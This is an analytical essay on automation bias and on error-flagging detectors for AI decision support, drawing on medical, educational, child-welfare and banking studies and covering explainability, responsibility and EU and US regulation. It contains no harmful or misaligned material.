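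The figures also suggest how sensitive a detector must be to help. If it catches a share *s* of the errors and users respond as these students did, they will miss 0.083*s* + 0.778(1 − *s*) of the errors. That is lower than the 49.1% missed with no alert system only if *s* is above about 0.41. The head-CT check flagged roughly a fifth of the product's errors. Radiologists may well respond differently from students, and the break-even point would be lower if the absence of a flag has a weaker effect by itself. But a detector that misses most errors can do net harm if its users rely on it, even without counting false alarms.

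### Accepting a model's errors

Other studies have examined what people do when a model is wrong and nothing warns them. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on a remote-monitoring task. Participants viewed each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction, AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, both, or neither.

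According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, so with the most inaccurate predictions participants were presumably more concerned about the non-emergency patients. The annotations did little to prevent this, even when they pointed out data that contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

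Physicians can also fail to notice that a model has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

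The physicians did not always follow the AI. All its answers in the final block were wrong, and the physicians must have rejected them in at least 58% of cases, since they could be right only by doing so. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which may have made the sounds harder to classify. It is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy was due to the AI, because there is no accuracy figure for physicians working alone on the same sounds. The AI's abrupt failure was also unlike most failures in practice, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

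People notice large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then while seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis. The raters clearly disagreed with 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Overall, they caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

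Some of the misses may have been differences of opinion, because the raters agreed only moderately with one another even before they saw the AI's scores. However, Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video itself. Errors that require outside knowledge would probably be harder to catch. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI spotted the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the video's explanation as essentially correct.

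### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. The county gave its call workers a tool that uses administrative records to predict how likely a child is to be the subject of another call or to be removed from home. The tool displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it also labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

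For more than a year, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The outcomes tended to support these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

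The workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They overrode wrong labels more often than usual but still followed most of them, probably partly because overriding a label required a supervisor's approval.

The workers had taken the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers caught so many errors. They could still hear the call and look up the underlying records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker trained after its introduction might do worse.

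Access to the data cannot fully explain this, since the participants in the Ohio State study also had the patients' data. But a call contains information that the tool never receives, whereas the nursing students mostly saw the kind of data that a monitoring model would use. Independent information may make an error easier to recognise. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The benchmark was also the tool's own corrected score rather than the child's actual situation.

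### Alert fatigue

Users who see too many flags may stop considering them, which is called *alert fatigue*. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years. A rule-based system raised 4.4 million alerts on 5.1 million medication orders, and staff overrode 95.2% of the alerts. The system raised 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients.

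About 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could trigger several of these. Doctors were supposed to give a reason for each override, but in 38% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu. Two-thirds of the reasons they typed were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Two clinical pharmacists examined 307 overridden alerts and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. Their sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, so duplicate-drug alerts made up a much smaller proportion of it than of the alerts the hospitals' doctors saw. Weighting each type by how often it occurred would raise the share of appropriate overrides to about 87%.

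The overrides of allergy alerts are more worrying. Staff overrode 91% of the standard drug-allergy alerts, and the pharmacists judged only 23 of the 37 overrides they sampled to be appropriate. If that sample was typical, staff wrongly overrode about 4,200 standard allergy alerts during the study. These alerts made up only 0.3% of the total, so a doctor would have seen hundreds of others for each one.

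The medical students dismissed only 8.3% of correct alerts, but they saw at most one alert per patient. The contrast is consistent with frequent alerts wearing people down, but the alerts and the users also differed in many other ways, and Alsaidan and colleagues did not compare the hospitals with others that had fewer alerts. On the ward described earlier, where an outlier-based system flagged only 0.4% of orders, staff changed the order after 43% of alerts.

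Fatigue is a particular risk for checks on accurate models, because these checks tend to raise mostly false alarms. Users who learn this from experience have good reason to pay less attention to flags, and they will then dismiss some correct ones too.

### Whether to show the flagged answer

When a detector flags an output, the system can show or hide it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested these options on 198 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A deferral rule had selected all 80 for a person to decide, and the model was right about exactly half.

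Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message about the model, and 61.9% of the time when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its answer. The researchers suggest that learning of the deferral led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Showing participants the model's answer lowered their accuracy on average, whether or not they were also told about the deferral.

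Showing people the model's answer without mentioning the deferral reduced their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers before seeing them, so seeing those answers could raise accuracy less than seeing wrong ones could lower it.

Whether showing flagged answers helps or hurts depends on how often they are wrong. The researchers chose the photographs so that half of the model's answers would be wrong, but across all the photographs the rule deferred, the model was right 57.7% of the time. At that rate, the same two effects would nearly cancel, and showing the answer would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. If most flags were false alarms, hiding the flagged answers would mostly deprive users of correct advice.

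Hiding an answer can also change a clinician's decision. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with a model that estimated the likelihood of each condition. One randomly chosen group saw every estimate. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates and a few correct ones.

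The table covers only the conditions for which the second group saw this message, or would have seen it:

| | No model | Estimates shown | Estimates hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the estimates eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not an assessment of the patient. The model could also defer on pneumonia while rating heart failure as likely, so clinicians may have settled on the diagnosis that was still displayed.

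Simulations such as those used to test CoDoC assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption but are not conclusive. The cases without the model always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the later errors. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the overall difference between 62% and 55% was not.

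The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. A real detector would probably produce worse results for both groups, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide. They hid every wrong estimate, and 89% of the estimates they hid were wrong.

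### Signals of reliability

Some systems mark how reliable each output is instead of flagging only the doubtful ones. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on one such system for mammograms, presented at the conference of the Radiological Society of North America. It labels each positive or negative AI result as reliable or uncertain. An uncertain label means the radiologist should rely on their own assessment.

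Radiologists found 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the reliability guidance (the article's summary gives 93%). Of the women they cleared, 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6% respectively did not have cancer. About a third of the women cleared by unaided radiologists therefore had cancer, so the test set must have contained a much larger share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Radiologists who notice this may read more cautiously.

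Neither specificity nor overall AUC differed by a statistically significant amount, so it is unclear whether the guidance made radiologists better at telling cancers from healthy tissue or mainly made them more willing to call a mammogram positive. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger studies with more diverse patients were needed.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar signal for advice from a language model in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three language models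 from different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the combination helped, but the trial did not test the traffic light without the benchmark figure. The overall score does not show how often physicians heeded a correct warning or abandoned a right answer because of an incorrect warning.

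A reassuring signal may reduce users' vigilance more than no signal does, because it gives them a reason to stop checking. If all three rating models shared one of ChatGPT's errors, the signal would be green. Qazi and colleagues tested the signal on errors they had inserted, which other models may detect more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Other remedies

Training users to be sceptical does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases, and about 70% did so. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given an error-free version. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

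Another proposal is to have users form their own view before they see the model's answer. In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians did this, and it did not improve their performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, so that gap is weak evidence that the method does harm, but the result does not support relying on it.

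In the teaching study, all raters recorded their own score before seeing the AI's. After seeing a planted error, they changed their score only 21% of the time, and just 17% of those changes moved it towards the planted score and away from the correct one. Having already recorded a score may have protected them, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first. Raters were no more willing to change their scores when the AI was right (17% of the time), so this reluctance would also limit the benefit of good advice.

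Neely recommends that organisations test their own reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. This would replace an assumption about human oversight with a measured catch rate, though it would not prevent errors by itself. To measure all four outcomes, a hospital would need planted errors with and without flags, as well as correct outputs with false flags. It could use past cases, so that a missed error would not harm a patient. It would also need a realistic number of ordinary correct outputs, because reviewers who see an error in every third case will probably be more alert than those who see one in every hundred.

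## Whether flagging can make up for opacity

A doctor who cannot see why a model recommended a drug might still use the recommendation safely if a flag appeared whenever it was likely to be wrong. The argument that flags can replace explanations has four steps:

1. Users of an opaque model cannot see why it produced a given output.
2. To use the output safely, they need to know whether it is reliable, not why the model produced it.
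3. Flags mark the unreliable outputs, so users can rely on the rest.
4. Flags can therefore replace explanations.

The first step is true by the definition of opacity. Whether flags mark the unreliable outputs is an empirical question, and depends on the detector. The head-CT check, for instance, flagged only about a fifth of the product's errors. The philosophical dispute is mostly about whether users need to know anything beyond an output's reliability. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the only purpose of explanations is safe use. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation for other reasons.

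### Trusting a reliable method without understanding it

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was reason enough to prescribe them. Some treatments with plausible explanations, however, have done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they expected this to stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

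*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a similar view of medical AI, called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people have good reason to believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff could then trust a reliable model's chemotherapy dose without knowing how the model calculated it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. It includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are artefacts of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

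Reliability in this sense requires more than a good test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape is not a sound indicator of criminality.

A process can be reliable overall and still give the wrong dose in a particular case. Flags partly address this by separating the outputs into groups with different error rates. In the earlier example, the model was wrong 10% of the time, but only 2.3% of its unflagged outputs were wrong, so a doctor has more reason to trust an unflagged output than the model's overall accuracy would justify.

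Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could accept the prediction and be putting safety first. Neither a flag nor an explanation of how the algorithm made its prediction would settle their disagreement.

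### Whether explanations would reveal the errors

The case for flags is stronger if the available explanations are poor at exposing errors. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a paper by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who distinguish interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow. Explainable AI keeps the opaque model and adds a simpler function that closely approximates its outputs. Because the opaque model still makes the decisions, the explanation may be wrong about a particular case.

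Durán and Jongsma argue that such an explanation raises the same problem again. If a second program lists the size, shape and colour of a mole as the features a skin-cancer classifier used, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the list. The second program may have left out a variable that mattered, and it may be just as opaque as the classifier.

Experiments have also been discouraging. Buijsman reviews studies in which people saw which features had influenced an AI's output, or which changes to the input would have altered it. These explanations did little or nothing to improve how people relied on the AI or how well they performed. But people who saw the explanations were also no better at predicting the AI's outputs, which suggests the explanations had not helped them understand it. The results are therefore evidence against current methods of explanation, but they provide little evidence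 about whether real understanding would help.

Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations tailored to the task made the AI's answers easier to check. The explanations reduced over-reliance and improved overall performance. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those given bare answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. An explanation seems most useful for catching errors when it gives the user something to verify, such as a step in an argument.

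Philosophers disagree about how much an approximate explanation is worth. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) warns that users may rely on a model too much if they mistake such an explanation for the model's reasons. Giving someone's reasons assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the paper argues that opaque models do not meet this condition. It recommends treating the explanations as causal instead.

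### When the detector is opaque too

Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation programs also applies to detectors. If one neural network flags the errors of another, the doctor has two outputs that nobody can explain. A doctor who doubts the flag would seem to need another detector to check it.

A defender of flags can reply that testing makes a further detector unnecessary. A hospital can run the detector on cases with known answers and count the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. For a reliabilist, a good record on such tests is enough reason to trust the detector. It is much harder to test whether an explanation faithfully describes what happened inside a network.

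But test results describe past cases, and it is hard to predict where an opaque detector will fail next. Buijsman mentions Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, causing cars to slow down on the motorway. The error is easy to understand in hindsight, because the two have a similar shape and colour. Engineers usually discover such errors only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the software well enough to predict them, and the same would be true of a detector's errors.

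Developers can also choose a simple model for the detector, even if the primary model is complex. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes a project at the European Central Bank that used a complex model to find records that probably needed correction in a database of securities, such as shares and bonds. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, to imitate the complex model.

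The published figures suggest that for every 100 records that needed attention, the complex model caught 83 and raised about 20 false alarms, while the decision tree caught 82 and raised about 29. For a database, a readable detector may be worth the extra false alarms, but the gap could be larger for tasks such as reading scans, where simple rules tend to work less well.

### What a reviewer needs besides a flag

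A flag without an explanation shows that an output may be wrong, but not what is wrong with it. This matters little to a radiologist who can diagnose independently from the scan, but more to a reviewer who cannot work out the right answer from the available information.

Mougan and colleagues describe a second project that is a good example. Banks in the euro area report large amounts of data to their supervisors, and these data are already checked for consistency using fixed rules. The researchers trained models to predict some of the reported figures from others, then ranked the figures by how far they were from the predictions. An expert who found a figure suspicious would ask the bank to confirm it.

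The expert had to tell the bank which figure had raised concern and what range would have been plausible, not just that a model had found its report unusual. The system provided both by converting its predictions back into the original units. Experts followed up a few of the flagged figures with banks, found cases of misreporting and had the data corrected. The paper does not give the number of cases or the share of flags that were right.

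For the securities database, the experts also needed to know which field in a record was most likely to be wrong. The researchers calculated small changes to the record that would have removed the flag. They ruled out changes that made no sense, such as moving a security's issue date to before its issuer existed.

Both projects checked reported data, not a model's recommendations, but a person reviewing a recommendation could need the same kind of help, and flags can provide some of it. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a framework from MIT researchers that raises a flag when a medical model's certainty exceeds the supporting evidence. The framework also suggests specific tests or a consultation with a specialist.

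Reviewers sometimes need such information as well as a flag, but this does not mean that the primary model has to be explainable. The banking experts needed to know what value to expect, and they could use that value without following every calculation behind it. Detectors based on past decisions or numerical predictions can readily supply an expected value, but a network trained only to estimate the chance of an error cannot. Its flags are therefore more useful to reviewers who can redo the whole task.

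### Reasons owed to the person affected

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and a perfect detector flags every wrong refusal. An applicant who was correctly refused would receive no explanation, because nobody would review an unflagged case. The applicant might still want to know what to change before applying again. Real detectors also miss errors, and applicants who do not know why they were refused will find it hard to show that their refusal was one of them.

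Several philosophers, whose arguments Buijsman brings together, hold that people are entitled to reasons for a decision even when giving them would not improve it. They offer two arguments that better accuracy does not answer. One is that people need reasons so that they can represent their own interests, both in planning how to meet the rules and in contesting mistakes. The other is that AI gives institutions power over people, and that this power is legitimate in a democracy only if the institutions explain how they use it.

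A bank could respond by publishing information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, the data it uses and its error rates for different groups. Researchers can also look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without seeing inside the model. Buijsman accepts that this information helps people challenge the use of a system. But it does not help an applicant who thinks the system is generally acceptable but made a mistake in their case.

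*Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes giving justifications instead of explanations. It distinguishes *motivating reasons*, which lead someone to a decision, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the decision whether or not anyone acted on them. It argues that an explanation requires motivating reasons, which AI systems cannot provide, while a justification requires only normative ones. On this view, a model that people can justify deserves trust even if they cannot explain it.

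A justification for refusing the loan applicant might be that their debts are too high for the requested loan. That would be a good reason even if nobody knew whether the model had used it. But if the model had used the applicant's postcode instead, paying off the debts might not change the decision, and the justification would hide possible discrimination. A justification can show that a decision was acceptable, but it is less useful to someone trying to get a different decision next time.

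An organisation can instead have people make the decisions that require reasons. Buijsman describes a health insurer that uses AI to score each claim and automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee decides all other claims without AI, and approves many of them. Every customer whose claim the insurer rejects can therefore speak to a person who knows the reasons.

Unlike an error detector, the insurer's system sends people every claim it might reject, not just the doubtful ones. If employees reviewed only the flagged rejections, nobody could explain the unflagged ones to customers. Flags could still help the insurer find claims it had paid by mistake. The system's drawback is that employees have to assess every claim below the cut-off, including many that a model could have rejected correctly.

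Buijsman also discusses a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests without indicating whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, so they can explain it without mentioning the AI. More generally, he recommends keeping the output of an opaque model separate from the final decision, and avoiding systems that reduce people to checking the model's answers.

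That recommendation is a problem for many uses of flags, because flags are usually meant to help people check a model's answers. But Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the difficulties people have in using it, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. The objection that people are owed reasons would remain.

### Responsibility for overruling a flag

If a doctor dismisses a correct flag and a patient suffers, it may be unclear how much blame the doctor deserves. In the earlier example of a model that was wrong 1% of the time, about six out of seven flags were false alarms. Dismissing a flag would usually have been right, but the doctor would still have to answer for the seventh case. If the detector gave no reason for its flags, the doctor would have had little basis for telling that case from the other six.

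*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot pass accountability to a system incapable of ethical judgement. This leaves the clinician accountable but does not show that they had a fair chance of avoiding the error. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the worry that putting a person in charge of an AI can create a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for the system's failures. They argue that people who oversee AI need the authority to question its outputs.

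*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) examines a similar problem that arises when an AI gives a second opinion on a physician's diagnosis. If two physicians with similar expertise and the same evidence disagree, which philosophers call *peer disagreement*, each has a reason to be less confident. The physicians can resolve the disagreement by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or both may decide they need more evidence.

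A physician cannot discuss a diagnosis with an opaque system as they could with a human colleague. They cannot confirm the diagnosis by examining the system's reasons, but they also cannot easily justify rejecting it. Language models can now write arguments for a diagnosis and respond to objections, which makes them more like a human colleague. But a written argument may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the physician still has to judge the argument on its merits.

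Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which a physician can proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis but has to consult another physician if it contradicts it. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. In their view, the first physician should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The diagnosis is still a good reason to ask someone else.

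The rule uses divergence to flag the physician's diagnosis, and nobody has to explain the AI's output. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no cases, the physician and the AI disagreed in 140. If a second physician, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, settled these cases, 14 of the decisions would be wrong. The first physician and the AI also made the same mistake in five cases, so the total would be 19 errors, compared with 50 for the AI alone and 100 for the first physician alone. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the errors would not be fully independent.

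*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) objects that agreement needs justifying too. A physician and an AI can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence. The physician can't tell whether the AI's answer confirms the diagnosis without knowing why the AI gave it. The paper concludes that the rule should require another physician's opinion in every case. In the example, that would mean 1,000 consultations instead of 140, and the AI would save no time.

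The objection is strongest when nobody has measured how often diagnoses are wrong when the model and the expert agree. In the example, fewer than 1% of such diagnoses were wrong, which would be a good reason to rely on agreement. For Jongsma and Sand, probably no error rate would be enough, because they hold that each case of agreement needs its own justification. But that standard would also rule out relying on many laboratory tests, which doctors trust largely because of their track record.

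The rule also depends on the physician making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a physician might look at the AI's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that matches it. They suggest both designing the AI to respond only after the physician has given a diagnosis and appealing to physicians' professional ethics.

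A hospital could adopt a similar rule, requiring doctors to get a colleague's opinion before overruling a flag. This would share the responsibility and produce a record of the reasons. But it would also make false alarms harder to overrule, as the need for a supervisor's approval probably did at the Allegheny County hotline.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Kandikatla and Radeljić, Article 14 states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it and detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and flags can help with this. But they must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Marking an output as doubtful would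 not by itself meet the requirement on interpretation.

Some detectors may be exempt from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act normally treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 6(3)(c) makes an exception for systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act gives the example of a system that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

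A detector that reviews decisions people have already made could therefore qualify. The wording fits less well if the detector checks a model's recommendation before anyone has decided, because there is no completed human assessment to review. The exception also applies only to the listed uses, which excludes AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices.

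Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems in most of the listed uses, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to describe the model's internal calculations, but a bank could not meet the requirement by telling an applicant that no flag had appeared.

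Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

According to the FDA's 2026 guidance, a product can avoid device regulation in the United States only if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Adding a detector to an opaque product would not meet this condition, because a flag does not reveal that basis. An adequate explanation can help a product meet it and avoid regulation, unless the software analyses images.
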